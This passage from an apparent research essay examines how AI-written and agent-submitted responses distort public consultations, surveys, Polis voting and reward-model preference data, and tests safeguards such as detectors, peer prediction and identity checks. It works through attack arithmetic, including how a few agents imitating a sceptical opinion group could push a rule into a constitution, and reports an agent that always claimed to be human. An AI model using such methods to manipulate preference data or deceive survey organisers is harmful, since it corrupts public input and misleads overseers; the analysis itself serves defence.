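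Philip Morris replied that users had stayed in control because they could edit the text and decide whether to send it. It accused anti-tobacco lobbyists of trying to discredit thousands of citizens whose views they disliked. The argument about control is reasonable for a vaper who already opposed the rules, read the text and agreed with it. It is weaker for someone whose letter contained an argument they had not chosen, since many people send a finished letter without reading it closely.

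Synhaeve objected in a Dutch parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s* (2026), that the tool was turning citizens into a conduit for the company's commercial position, and said that British American Tobacco was using a similar one. The Dutch advertising watchdog ruled against the campaign in August. TabakNee's *Your Choice Campaign PMI is Prohibited Advertising* (2026) reports that the watchdog found that the campaign and the tool strongly steered people and breached the ban on tobacco advertising. It did not rule on whether the comments were authentic. The Commission said it would take AI campaigns into account when it weighed the responses, which leaves open how much a sincere comment written with the tool should count.

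### False identity, duplicated text and AI help

A response can have a false sender, copied text or an AI author without the other two, though people often discuss these cases as the same kind of fraud.

| Case | Did real people agree to the responses? | Was the text duplicated? | Did a language model write it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | No | No, each comment was different | Yes |
| UK vaping consultation, 2023 | Apparently not | Many responses were copies | Nothing reported shows this |
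| South Coast, 2025 | Two of five said yes, three said no | Not established | The company says no |
| EU tobacco rules, 2026 | Apparently, in most cases | Shared arguments in varying words | Yes, for about a third |

A false identity is the most serious of the three because it adds a respondent who did not take part. It does not require AI. In an earlier consultation, on tobacco taxes, the Commission received what it believed were fake submissions in the names of public health experts. According to Tobacco Reporter's *EU Suspects ‘Coordinated’ Interference in Tobacco Tax Feedback*, these arrived in the final hours, along with thousands of largely anonymous responses that repeated industry arguments.

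Duplicated text is weaker evidence of wrongdoing. A thousand people may honestly sign the same letter, and officials can count a thousand supporters while considering the argument once. A writer in The Critic argues that the 18,480 responses to the tobacco tax consultation were unremarkable for a tax that would affect tens of millions of people. He points out that a 2018 EU consultation on daylight saving time received 4.6 million responses without any conspiracy. He is right that a large response doesn't prove fraud, but this doesn't explain the submissions in the names of experts who apparently hadn't sent them.

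A response written with AI help can still be honest. The UK Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom-of-information law, considers an AI-drafted request to be a request like any other. The law requires applicants to write in, give a name and an address for correspondence, and describe the information they want, but not to compose the sentences themselves. The same reasoning applies to someone who finds official language difficult and asks a chatbot to turn an angry paragraph about their landlord into a letter that the council will understand.

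AI drafting can still burden a public body, because a letter takes seconds to produce and perhaps hours to answer. British authorities may already refuse vexatious requests, however the applicant wrote them, and that seems a better test than whether the prose sounds like a chatbot's. The Commissioner's position applies less well to consultations. The right answer to a request for documents doesn't depend on how many other people asked, but officials may also treat consultation responses as evidence of how many people hold a view, so they have to know that each sender exists and agrees with the text.

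The UK consultation's contamination rate before cleaning was at least 76%, if the health department identified the bots correctly. The EU consultation's rate could be well below 35%, the share of responses that AI had apparently written, or above 35% if many of the human-looking responses were false. Nobody has enough information to estimate the rate for the South Coast emails.

### Why a recruited panel is harder to flood

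OpenAI's open feedback forms could be flooded in the same way, and so could a developer's public request for comments on a draft constitution. A vape maker that wanted chatbots to describe vapes as a "less harmful alternative" would have much the same reason to organise responses as it has in a tobacco consultation. The benefit might even be larger, because one sentence in a constitution can affect the model's answers to many people.

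Collective Constitutional AI, PRISM and Community Alignment recruited participants through companies, and none reported an organised campaign. Recruitment makes a flood of responses difficult because it limits the number of participants. The UK form had no limit, so the bots were able to more than quadruple the number of responses. Collective Constitutional AI had about 1,000 places with demographic quotas, so once the company had found enough men over 65, no more could join. To reach the UK bots' 76% share, an attacker would have had to fill about 766 of those places, using believable panel accounts with the right mix of demographic details.

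Even an honest campaign would struggle to get its supporters onto a survey panel. Klink's team could direct half a million people to the air district's inbox, but it could not have told a survey company whom to invite. This makes a panel better for learning what the population thinks, since an open form mostly attracts people who care strongly about the subject, as the age figures in the UK consultation suggest. But a panel of 1,000 people excludes nearly everyone, while an open form gives everyone a chance to speak.

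The usual motives also differ. People who cheat for a fee have no common reason to favour one side, whereas somebody who floods a consultation wants a particular answer. The 90,833 identical votes on disposable vapes, for example, all pushed the result in one direction. A small number of coordinated responses can therefore distort the result more than the same number of careless ones.

Quotas give less protection against an attacker who already controls some panel accounts. A false participant who fills a quota place adds a response and also keeps out a real person from that group.

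How organisers use the responses matters as much as how they collect them. If OpenAI's staff read an open form only to find problems they had overlooked, a thousand copies of one complaint would waste their time and add only one idea. Those copies could change the model's rules, however, if staff counted them as a measure of public demand. A developer with both a panel and an open form would therefore do best to take its percentages only from the panel and use the form for suggestions.

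## How much AI-written input it takes to change a result

None of the three alignment projects reports recalculating its results without suspected AI contributions, so nobody knows how much AI changed them. One can calculate how far a given amount of AI-written input could move a result if one assumes how AI-written responses differ from genuine ones.

### Shifting a percentage

Let *p* be the share of genuine participants who agree with a statement, *q* the share of contaminated responses that agree, and *c* the contamination rate. The organisers will then observe:

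observed agreement = (1 − c)p + cq

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) also describes noisy preference data as a mixture of a reliable source and an unreliable one.

The error is the observed figure minus *p*, or c(q − p). It can't exceed *c*, so a contamination rate of 1% moves a percentage by at most one point. Retraction Watch reported a rate of under 1% for agents at 12 of 13 survey companies. If the detector caught nearly all of them, that rate would hardly affect most averages. Collecting more responses makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce this error if the contamination rate stays the same.

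Suppose 1,000 people vote on a proposed rule and 450 agree. Somebody then adds 100 AI agents that all vote in favour. Support rises from 45% to 50% (550 out of 1,100), and the contamination rate is 9.1%. On a panel with exactly 1,000 places, the agents would displace real people, and 91 agents would be enough to reach 50%.

Both figures assume that every agent votes the same way. Less uniform agents need larger numbers:

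| Agreement among contaminated responses (q) | Contamination rate that raises 45% to 50% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 14.3% |
| 60% | 33.3% |
| 45% | No rate is enough |

Organisers can rarely solve the formula for *p*, because they would need to know both *c* and *q*. But if they can put an upper limit on *c*, they can calculate a range for *p*. With 50% observed agreement and a contamination rate of up to 9.1%, the true figure lies between 45%, if all the contaminated responses agreed, and 55%, if none did. With the same contamination rate, a rule with 80% observed support would keep its majority, while a rule with 52% might not.

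If people use chatbots only to save time, and the chatbots agree with a statement about as often as the participants do, the average barely changes, but differences between people shrink. Suppose 70% of 500 younger people and 30% of 500 older people agree with a rule. Chatbots then answer for a fifth of each group and agree half the time. Observed agreement becomes 66% among the younger people and 34% among the older ones. Overall agreement is still 50%, but the gap between the groups has fallen from 40 points to 32.

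AI-written answers can also reduce the spread of responses. PRISM's participants rated how important it was for an AI to be aligned with values, and Kirk and colleagues report an average of 54 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 26. If a chatbot that always chose 54 had replaced a random fifth of these answers, the average would be the same, but the standard deviation would fall to about 23. A developer who checked only the average would miss the change, and one who looked at the spread would underestimate how much people disagree.

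### Close election polls

Westwood calculated how many AI agents it would take to change the results of seven national polls from the final week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls had an average of 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 agents, all favouring the same candidate, could have changed which candidate was leading. It would have taken 55 to 97 agents to put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

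These numbers are small mainly because the polls were close. In a poll of 1,599 people, 52 extra votes for the trailing side cancel a lead of about three percentage points, but cancelling a ten-point lead would take 160.

Westwood also considered averages of several polls, which ought to be harder to manipulate. In his simulation, an attacker added fewer than 30 responses to each sample of 1,500 in five out of ten polls. This was enough to make a narrow lead look like a tie, and each altered poll still looked plausible by itself.

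The calculation assumes that the agents obtain accounts, receive invitations to the right polls and avoid removal, so it doesn't answer the objection by Rothschild and colleagues about managed panels. But it shows that an attacker might need only a few dozen accounts per poll, which would presumably be harder to notice than several hundred. Westwood expects the risk to be highest for polls that take anyone who clicks on a link, and thinks polls that choose addresses or telephone numbers at random are probably immune.

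Few votes on AI rules are as evenly divided as a presidential election, but a rule can be close to a cutoff even when most people like it.

### Added votes in Polis

Collective Constitutional AI chose its principles by group-aware consensus, a score that depends on which opinion group the votes come from as well as on their number. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give the formula. For each group *g* and statement *s*, the software estimates the probability that a member agrees:

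P(agree | g, s) = (1 + agree votes in g) / (2 + all votes in g)

The extra 1 and 2 smooth the estimate, so it starts at one half before anyone has voted and a single early vote can't make it 0% or 100%. A "pass" counts as a vote, so it lowers the estimate just as a "disagree" does. Polis then multiplies the estimates for all the groups together.

Huang and colleagues report a median score of 0.70, just below the cutoff of 0.723, so many statements probably scored close to the cutoff. If all 38,252 of the project's votes were on the 275 statements that passed moderation, each statement received about 139 votes on average.

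Suppose, then, that two groups cast 70 votes each on a statement. In the first group 66 people agree, and in the second 52 do. The score is (67/72) × (53/72) = 0.685, which is too low. Fourteen added votes in favour have very different effects in the two groups:

| Where the 14 agreeing votes go | First group's estimate | Second group's estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.931 | 0.736 | 0.685 |
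| First group, which mostly agrees | 0.942 | 0.736 | 0.693 |
| Second group, which disagrees more | 0.931 | 0.779 | 0.725 |

In the second group, 14 votes are enough to put the rule in the constitution. In the first group it would take 209, because agreement there is already so high that extra votes hardly raise it.

Keeping a rule out is easier. If 58 people in the second group had agreed instead of 52, the score would have been 0.763, well above the cutoff. Four added votes against the rule, or four added passes, in either group would lower it to 0.722.

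Polis assigns participants to groups by how they vote across all the statements, so an attacker can't simply choose a group. But the project required 30 votes before anyone could add a statement, so an agent could use most of its votes to imitate the more sceptical group and then vote differently on one rule. The attacker would need to know something about how that group votes, and could learn this from Polis itself if the organisers turn on its optional map of opinions.

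Agents that all vote alike might form a group of their own, since Polis tries between two and five groups and keeps the number that separates the voters best. The score is a product with one factor per group, so a group of agents could bring a statement's score close to zero by rejecting it. Because the score protects minorities from being outvoted, it would also protect a false minority made up of agents.

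Early votes can also affect what real participants see. Polis shows statements in a partly random order, and a statement's weight in that order depends on the square of its estimated agreement. After ten votes, a statement with nine agreements has 25 times the weight of a statement with one, other things being equal. A few agents that vote early could therefore make a new idea less likely to reach people who might have supported it.

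All of this assumes a fixed cutoff, but Huang and colleagues ranked the statements and stopped when they had enough ideas. Agents that agreed with everything would therefore have raised most scores together and changed the list much less.

### Many similar answers

Suppose 300 people send in AI-written suggestions, and half of them ask for more transparency. This looks like strong evidence of demand, but it might mostly show what one chatbot tends to suggest. Statisticians deal with this problem by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would give the same precision:

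effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula for effective sample size when answers are yes-or-no. If a share *p* of *n* answers are "yes" and the answers are independent, the variance of their average is p(1 − p)/n. Correlated answers tend to err in the same direction, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, where *r* is the average correlation between answers. Dividing *n* by this factor gives the effective sample size. To use the formula on free text, researchers first have to code each answer, for example by whether it mentions transparency.

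If *r* is 0.2, then 300 answers carry about as much information as five independent ones (300/60.8 ≈ 4.9). More answers would barely help, because the effective size can never exceed 1/*r*, which is five here.

The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and nobody appears to have measured *r* for AI-written contributions to a public-input process. Xu and Malkin calculated similarity scores for survey answers, but these can't be used as *r* because they measure closeness in meaning, not correlation.

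Correlations measured in tests of language models as judges are often higher. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items and found that the panel was worth about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 between the models' errors. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth between one and two independent ratings. For the most repetitive model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the equivalent number of independent ratings only from 1.116 to 1.123. These models all received the same instructions. Survey participants write their own prompts and may edit the result, so the correlation between their answers could be lower.

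Mixing such answers with human ones can be worse than having fewer answers. If a sample contains 700 independent human answers and 300 AI-written ones with a pairwise correlation of 0.2, and each kind averages 50% agreement in the long run, its effective size is only 53. The organisers would report a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for 1,000 people, but the real margin would be nearly 14. Because the 300 AI-written answers are correlated, the result depends heavily on which answer the most popular chatbot tends to give that month. Deleting all 300 would reduce the margin to just under 4 points.

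Votes and rankings have the same problem. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes chatbot answers as "cheap signals" that workers can obtain without effort and that may agree with one another more closely than careful human judgements do. Organisers who treat agreement between annotators as a sign of quality could therefore mistake a contaminated dataset for a good one.

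### Effects on a reward model

The same mixture formula applies when chatbots make some of the comparisons used to train a reward model. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. The chatbots' choices move that gap towards what it would be if chatbots had made all the comparisons.

Models' preferences differ from people's in known ways. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that models used as judges preferred answers with more structure, such as lists, 89.5% of the time. Features such as length, structure and jargon had an average correlation of +0.36 with trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

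Suppose 40% of people prefer the structured answer to a personal question, and chatbots choose it at the measured rate of 89.5%. At a contamination rate of 20%, the observed preference for it is almost exactly 50%, so the reward model no longer learns that people prefer plain prose. At 30%, it learns the opposite, and training pushes the chatbot towards lists.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, list other biases of AI judges, including a preference for whichever answer comes first and for answers from models similar to themselves. The second bias could make a new model more like its predecessors. They also warn that mixing a few human comparisons into a large set of AI ones doesn't generally remove such biases. They propose having the AI judge pairs that people have already judged, measuring how the two sets of choices differ,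 and subtracting the difference during training. This works only if the developer knows which choices came from people. If the supposedly human set contains undisclosed AI choices, the AI judge will seem closer to people than it is, and the correction will be too small.

AI-written responses can also make a contested question look settled. Reward models learn to predict the majority's choice, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that developers often remove comparisons with a lot of disagreement or give them less weight. If people split evenly between two answers about religion, and chatbots supply 30% of the choices and always pick the first answer, the observed split is 65 to 35. Developers who might have discarded the comparison as too divisive could now treat it as a clear preference.

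The damage is probably greatest in small groups whose views differ from those of existing models. Averaging already puts these groups at a disadvantage. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites evidence that models predict minority annotators' preferences poorly even when they predict the majority's well. Language models also over-represent Western views, as *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) notes, so the difference between *q* and *p* should tend to be larger for, say, participants in a country with more traditional values than for Americans.

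AI-written responses distort results more when the sample is small. Suppose that five of the roughly 27 people in one of PRISM's smaller national studies let a chatbot choose their answers, and that it always picks an answer that 30% of people in that country prefer. The observed share choosing that answer would be 43% in the country's sample, while the share in the whole dataset would move by at most 0.3 points.

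Such clusters can arise by chance. If 5% of participants delegate their choices and are scattered at random across 33 groups of 27 people, there is about a 77% chance that at least one group has four or more of them, with four being about 15% of the group. A country can therefore be badly affected even when the average for the whole project is low.

### Experiments with corrupted and AI-made labels

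Recent experiments have tested parts of this reasoning on preference datasets, but none mixed undisclosed chatbot answers into a public-input process. In the closest experiment, reported in *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of human comparisons after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in up to half of the pairs. Halving the reward margin, the average difference in score between preferred and rejected answers, took swaps in 16.3% of pairs for a small model and 32.6% for a larger one.

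Swapping a label always makes it wrong, but choosing at random does so only half the time, so swapping 16.3% of labels has the same average effect as replacing about 33% of them with random choices. Swapping 32.6% is equivalent to replacing about 65%. A reward model can therefore tolerate a lot of careless clicking.

The usual check, accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred, barely showed the damage. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu also had corrupted reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels swapped, their picks were no better than random, yet the scores they gave those picks kept rising as they had more answers to choose from. The model trained on pure noise tended to score answers by their length.

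Which labels were wrong also mattered. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in score nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest difference left it mostly intact. Chatbots probably disagree with people most often on close calls, so AI choices could do more harm than random errors at the same rate, though Wu didn't test this with real AI choices.

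The mixture formula treats *p* as a fixed fact about the participants, but his experiment with people suggests that part of it may depend on how the organisers ask. He recruited 50 people on Prolific to compare chatbot answers and sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of these switches, and some explained in detail why the rejected answer was better.

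Other experiments replaced human labels with AI ones completely. In *RLTHF* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's choices had a win rate of 49.2% on HH-RLHF, compared with 55.7% for one trained on human choices. On a dataset of summaries the difference was much smaller, 59.2% against 60.2%. People may agree more about what makes a good summary than a good conversation, which would leave less room for *q* to differ from *p*. When the researchers hand-corrected the 6–7% of AI labels most likely to be wrong, the resulting models did better than those trained entirely on human labels on both datasets.

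*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also found that AI help raised annotators' agreement with reference labels on subjective comparisons, from 76% for those working alone to 84% for those with the best AI tools. AI assistance evidently doesn't have to make preference data worse. But the researchers had designed and documented this assistance, and matching a reference label is a poor measure of success when the aim is to learn how people disagree. They also found that mixing opposite preferences in one dataset tended to make the reward model learn superficial features such as text format.

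A few votes can change a result when two options are nearly tied, a risk that Westwood's finding also shows for close polls. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two of 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models, was enough to change which model ranked first. Both of the leading models were versions of GPT-4. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so removing two at random would be very unlikely to change the leader.

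Developers can try to clean a dataset before training, but the cleaning may favour existing models too. Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. One of the best removed a comparison if most of six existing reward models scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. On Anthropic's dataset, this raised the average score of the trained model's answers from 6.0 to 7.3, but another reward model gave those scores, so the test partly measures agreement with models. A filter like this would remove some random errors, but it would also keep a chatbot's typical choices and discard those of a person whose preferences don't match any existing model's.

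## Tests of safeguards and what they cost participants

Organisers can discourage AI use in advance, check responses as they arrive, or verify who is taking part, rather than rely on cleaning the dataset afterwards. Researchers have tested many of these measures in paid tasks and academic surveys, but not in a public-input process. The measures also exclude or misjudge some honest people, and a project that wants participants from many cultures could lose more of them.

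### Asking people not to use AI

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, tested ways to stop crowd workers from using language models. In early July 2023 they asked 168 workers on the crowdwork platform Prolific to summarise a medical abstract and said nothing about AI. Their classifier attributed about a third of the summaries to a language model.

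Later that month they gave the same task to 720 workers, whom they divided at random into nine groups of about 80. Some instructions didn't mention AI, some asked for a summary in the worker's own words, and some told workers not to use ChatGPT or similar models and warned of monitoring. The researchers combined each instruction with one of three versions of the page. One had no obstacle, one showed the abstract as an image so that nobody could copy its text, and one disabled copying and pasting. The classifier estimated these rates of AI use:

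| Instruction | No obstacle | Abstract as an image | No copying or pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The strictest combinations cut AI use by a little over 40%. The groups were so small that most of the smaller differences could be chance, but politely asking participants to use their own words clearly achieved little by itself.

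The explicit ban also made people less willing to admit using AI. Without an obstacle, the ban lowered the classifier's estimate of AI use only from 27.6% to 24.0%, while the share of workers who said they had used AI fell from 15.8% to 3.0%. Of the 31 workers who left near-certain signs of AI use, such as finishing faster than anyone could read and type, only 11 admitted it. Organisers face the same choice between preventing AI use and measuring it well when they disable paste, which deters some people but removes the paste records that would have identified others.

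The effect on quality is harder to judge. Summaries classified as AI-written kept more of the abstract's key terms (40.1%, compared with 31.2% for the rest) but were much more alike. Among summaries classified as human-written, none of the safeguards increased variety, and the explicit ban lowered the number of key terms by 6.2%. The warning may have made people write worse summaries, or the classifier may have missed some AI-written summaries in the other groups, which would have raised the figure there. Key terms matter in a medical summary but hardly at all in an opinion about how a chatbot should behave.

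Xu and Malkin tried similar measures in their drone survey. They suspected AI use in four of the 50 Prolific participants who received no instruction and in none of the 50 they had asked to avoid AI. Even if the request had no effect, all four would have had about a 6% chance of being in the first group. On MTurk, disabling copy and paste lowered AI use but made the data worse.

WULab's *How to Detect and Safeguard Against AI in Online Surveys*, a guide from a research lab at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, repeats Prolific's claim that a clear reminder can reduce AI-assisted responses by more than 60%. That is much larger than the 13% reduction in the 2023 experiment from a ban without any obstacle to using AI. The effect probably depends on how tempting it is to use AI for the task, and summarising a medical paper, as participants did in the experiment, is among the most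 tempting survey tasks.

These measures target AI-assisted responses. An instruction can also stop some agents. In Xu and Malkin's trials, ordinary browser agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity often identified themselves as AI and refused surveys that weren't meant for them. But Westwood's agent always said it was human.

### Scoring answers when nobody knows the correct one

Votes and rankings contain no prose to examine. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang and colleagues propose a way to score the people who give them, based on a family of methods called peer prediction. The organisers have a chatbot answer the same questions as the participants. They then take the questions on which the chatbot gave one particular answer, say "yes", and calculate for each participant:

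score = P(agrees with a peer on the same question) − P(agrees with a peer's answer to a different question)

They repeat this for the questions on which the chatbot said "no" and average the results. Someone who copies the chatbot gives the same answer to every question in each set, so they agree with peers equally often whether or not the questions match, and score about zero. Someone who considers each question agrees with other careful people in ways the chatbot's answers don't predict, and so scores above zero.

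This works only if several people answer the same questions and the organisers' chatbot resembles the one participants used. People must also agree with one another more than chatbots agree with people or with other chatbots, once the organisers' chatbot's answers are taken into account. Zhang and colleagues tested this last condition with five models and found that it generally held when the organisers used the same model as the cheaters. When the organisers used a different model, the chatbots' answers often still overlapped with people's. For organisers who don't know which model to expect, the researchers suggest scoring everyone against several models and keeping each person's lowest score.

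The method's proven guarantee covers people who answer some questions honestly and copy or guess the rest, but not people who form an opinion and then let a chatbot change it. That is one of the more likely ways to use AI in a ranking task.

To test the method, the researchers replaced some of the people in existing datasets with simulated cheaters. One dataset, similar to what an alignment project might collect, has 10,461 comparisons of model answers by labellers from Prolific. When the cheaters copied GPT-4, a randomly chosen original labeller outscored a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the best older methods. On social media comments that MTurk workers had labelled as toxic or not, the improvement was only from 89% to 91%. In the Prolific dataset, some of the original labellers scored below the average cheater. A few may have been cheating already, but others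 may have had hard questions.

It is doubtful whether the method suits questions of value, because it treats participants as interchangeable and assumes that each question has an underlying answer that careful people tend to find. Suppose instead that 90 of 100 participants give the same answers to a long list of yes-or-no questions, and the other ten share a different set of answers that matches the majority's on half of the questions. Suppose also that "yes" and "no" are equally common and that the chatbot's answers are unrelated to anyone's.

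| Participant | Agreement on the same question | Agreement on different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the majority | 95% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Member of the minority | 55% | 50% | 0.05 |
| Person who copies the chatbot | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The honest minority is almost indistinguishable from the cheater. If its members disagreed with the majority on every question, they would score −0.4, well below the cheater. A person whose sincere views matched the chatbot's would also score zero.

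Scoring people only against others from their own group would help, but the organisers would have to know which groups matter and have enough members of each. This couldn't work for PRISM's conversations, because participants wrote their own prompts and rarely judged the same answers. For a project about values, the scores might give a rough picture of a whole dataset, but they are a poor reason to remove any participant.

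### Text detectors and short answers

Detectors look for AI-written prose, whether a person pasted it in or an agent produced it. On long texts, the best ones rarely flag human writing as AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on university application essays from before ChatGPT and found that both very rarely labelled one "AI". An essay by a person who had AI help with wording would more likely be labelled "mixed". Counting that label as a detection too raised Pangram's false-positive rate sharply and GPTZero's only slightly. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when its less confident verdicts were also counted.

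AI writing is much harder to detect in short answers. *Detecting LLM-Generated Short Answers and Effects on Learner Performance* (2025) found that GPTZero classified 70% of learners' short answers correctly, and a model trained for the task classified 80% correctly.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, explain part of the problem. Many detectors score every token, which is a word or part of a word, and average the scores. The average varies more in a short text, just as a percentage varies more in a small poll. If a detector's threshold wrongly flags a certain share of human texts that are *n₀* tokens long, the share for human texts of *n* tokens will be:

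share wrongly flagged = 1 − Φ(z × √(n/n₀))

Φ is the cumulative probability of the normal curve, and *z* is the number of standard deviations that gives the original share. By this formula, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts at one length will flag about 12% at a quarter of that length. In tests on real text, a detector called Binoculars, with its threshold set to flag 5% of human texts at 200 tokens, flagged 29% at 10 tokens. The formula assumes that the average human score doesn't change with length. For two other detectors it did change, and they wrongly flagged fewer short human texts but also caught very few short AI-written ones.

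Janga and Zhan set a separate threshold for each text length so that detectors wrongly flagged about 5% of human-written texts. The detector Binoculars then caught 59% of AI-written texts at 200 tokens and 10.5% at 10 tokens, roughly the length of a typical rule in Collective Constitutional AI. If a chatbot wrote 100 of 1,000 such rules, Binoculars would catch about 11 of them and wrongly flag about 45 of the 900 written by people, so about four out of five flagged rules would be human-written. The detectors tested were free, and commercial ones may do better. Still, Janga and Zhan recommend against making a decision about an individual from a short-text detector alone, and their results support this.

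How well detectors work also depends on how people use AI. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* uses real answers from three surveys that predate modern chatbots, along with AI versions produced in three ways. The best existing detectors were fairly good at recognising answers that a model had written from the question alone. They did worse on human answers that a model had polished, and were close to guessing when an agent imitated a particular respondent throughout a survey.

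The researchers improved on this by comparing all of a respondent's answers. Agents tended to answer more optional questions than people did, keep their answers similar in length and avoid very short ones. With the threshold set to flag 5% of real people, this method caught 28% of the agents, compared with 12% for the best existing detectors. It needs several open questions and at least five answers from the same survey that are known to be human. It could also flag a conscientious person who fills in every box.

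### Behavioural checks

Keystroke and paste records help identify AI-assisted text, while mouse movements and puzzles are mainly meant to catch agents. Prolific's check for AI-written text examines more than 15 behaviours, such as pasting and switching tabs. Prolific says the check has a false-positive rate of 0.6% and that 98.7% of the responses it flagged in testing involved AI.

Precision depends on how common AI use is. If both figures come from the same test, at least 31% of the responses must have involved AI, because otherwise false flags would have made up a larger share of all flags. In a project where only 1% of responses involve AI, a check with the same false-positive rate would have a precision of 63% at best, so more than a third of the people it flagged would not have used AI. An organiser could therefore place too much confidence in the check even if the company's claim is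 accurate.

When it validated its agent check, the company also tried several common alternatives, and all of them made mistakes:

| Check | Agent runs caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| Risk score from reCAPTCHA, Google's bot test | 96% | 7% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| Questions that people shouldn't be able to answer | 47% | 31% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
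| Consistency checks | 30% | 15% |

Prolific sells a product that competes with these methods, so it benefits if they look bad. It also chose people with the highest approval ratings, and newcomers to surveys might fail more often. But a group of eating disorder researchers reached a similar view of which tasks are useful. *Initial Attempts to Detect or Screen Out AI Responses Prove Elusive* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's agent behaved differently from people in video tasks, online games and reCAPTCHA.

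Some people can't do these tasks. A blind participant can't judge a visual illusion, someone answering on a phone has no mouse, and a video may not play properly on a slow connection. An automatic rule could remove all of these people even though they did nothing wrong.

### Verified identity and one response per person

A survey company might check identity by comparing an official document with a live picture of the account holder. This makes it harder to run many panel accounts or send a mass submission under made-up names. Identity checks do little to stop AI-assisted responses or simple agents, because a verified person can still submit an AI-written answer or give an agent the survey link.

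Checks against official records can also fail to confirm real people, as Pew's search of voter records did with adults who weren't registered to vote. A passport check would instead exclude people without documents, such as some refugees and some of the very poor, however honestly they answered.

Proof-of-personhood credentials are meant to reveal less. An issuer uses a document, a meeting or a biometric scan to check once that somebody is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The person can then prove this to a website without giving a name. If the system creates a different code for each website, an organiser can reject a second response from the same holder but can't track that person on other websites. This suits a project like Collective Constitutional AI, which collected no names. But none of the three alignment projects reports using such a credential, and nobody appears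 to have published error rates for one in a survey. Holders could lend or sell their credentials, and people who distrust the issuer may refuse to sign up.

Limiting each person to one response is the main defence against mass submission. It would have made the mass submission of UK vaping responses very difficult, since the organiser would have needed tens of thousands of people. The easy way to enforce the limit is to accept one response per internet address, but families, libraries and some mobile networks share addresses, so this would exclude some people. It would exclude more in places where few households have their own connection. WULab warns that researchers in Europe must also ensure that any use of internet addresses complies with data-protection law.

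Meeting participants in person or on a video call is the strongest protection against agents and invented people. A supervisor in the room can also prevent AI assistance, though on a call the participant may have a chatbot open in another window. Tests can still misjudge people who are met in person. In the study of seven platforms, 2.4% of those who took the agent tests in person failed them. Live meetings are hard for participants who can't travel, take time off or find a camera and a quiet room. Participants may also be less frank about religion or politics when somebody is watching. But live contact can also help people take part, as the support calls for older annotators in Community Alignment did.

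### Annotation studies that combine several measures

WULab advises researchers to combine several indicators rather than rely on a single flag, and to have a person review automated flags. Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) combined several measures in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, where they asked Prolific participants to judge whether Reddit posters were in distress. They wanted raters from particular communities, such as veterans, mothers and non-binary people. They prohibited AI, blocked known agent browsers, added attention checks, and flagged anyone who copied a post's text.

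Screening flagged 38% of the people who began the study, and they went no further. The 321 raters who remained gave 9,587 judgements, only 43 short of the 30 each that the researchers had asked for, so nearly all the losses came at screening. The study had no comparison group without these measures, so it can't show how much AI use they prevented. Copying text is also weak evidence of AI use, since a person might copy a phrase to look it up or translate it. The 38% figure is far above most estimates of AI use on Prolific, which makes it hard to believe that all of these people were cheating.

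In one post, a veteran denied being in a crisis and then described going to sleep with clenched hands, unable to tell whether a heart attack was coming on. Among the raters who passed, veterans as a group judged the distress moderate or worse, while outsiders judged it mild. One veteran explained that much of what veterans feel "has to be read between the lines". The difference across all the communities was modest, but a method that rewards agreement with the whole pool would count the veterans' insight as error. Aquilina and colleagues avoided this by combining judgements separately within each community.

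### Why multicultural projects have more to lose

People who write in a second language could face several of these problems together. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Professional human editing raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%, so some detectors evidently respond to style as well as authorship. Jeong works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. The study also had no native speakers for comparison, so it can't show that the detectors treat non-native writers worse, though earlier research it cites did find this.

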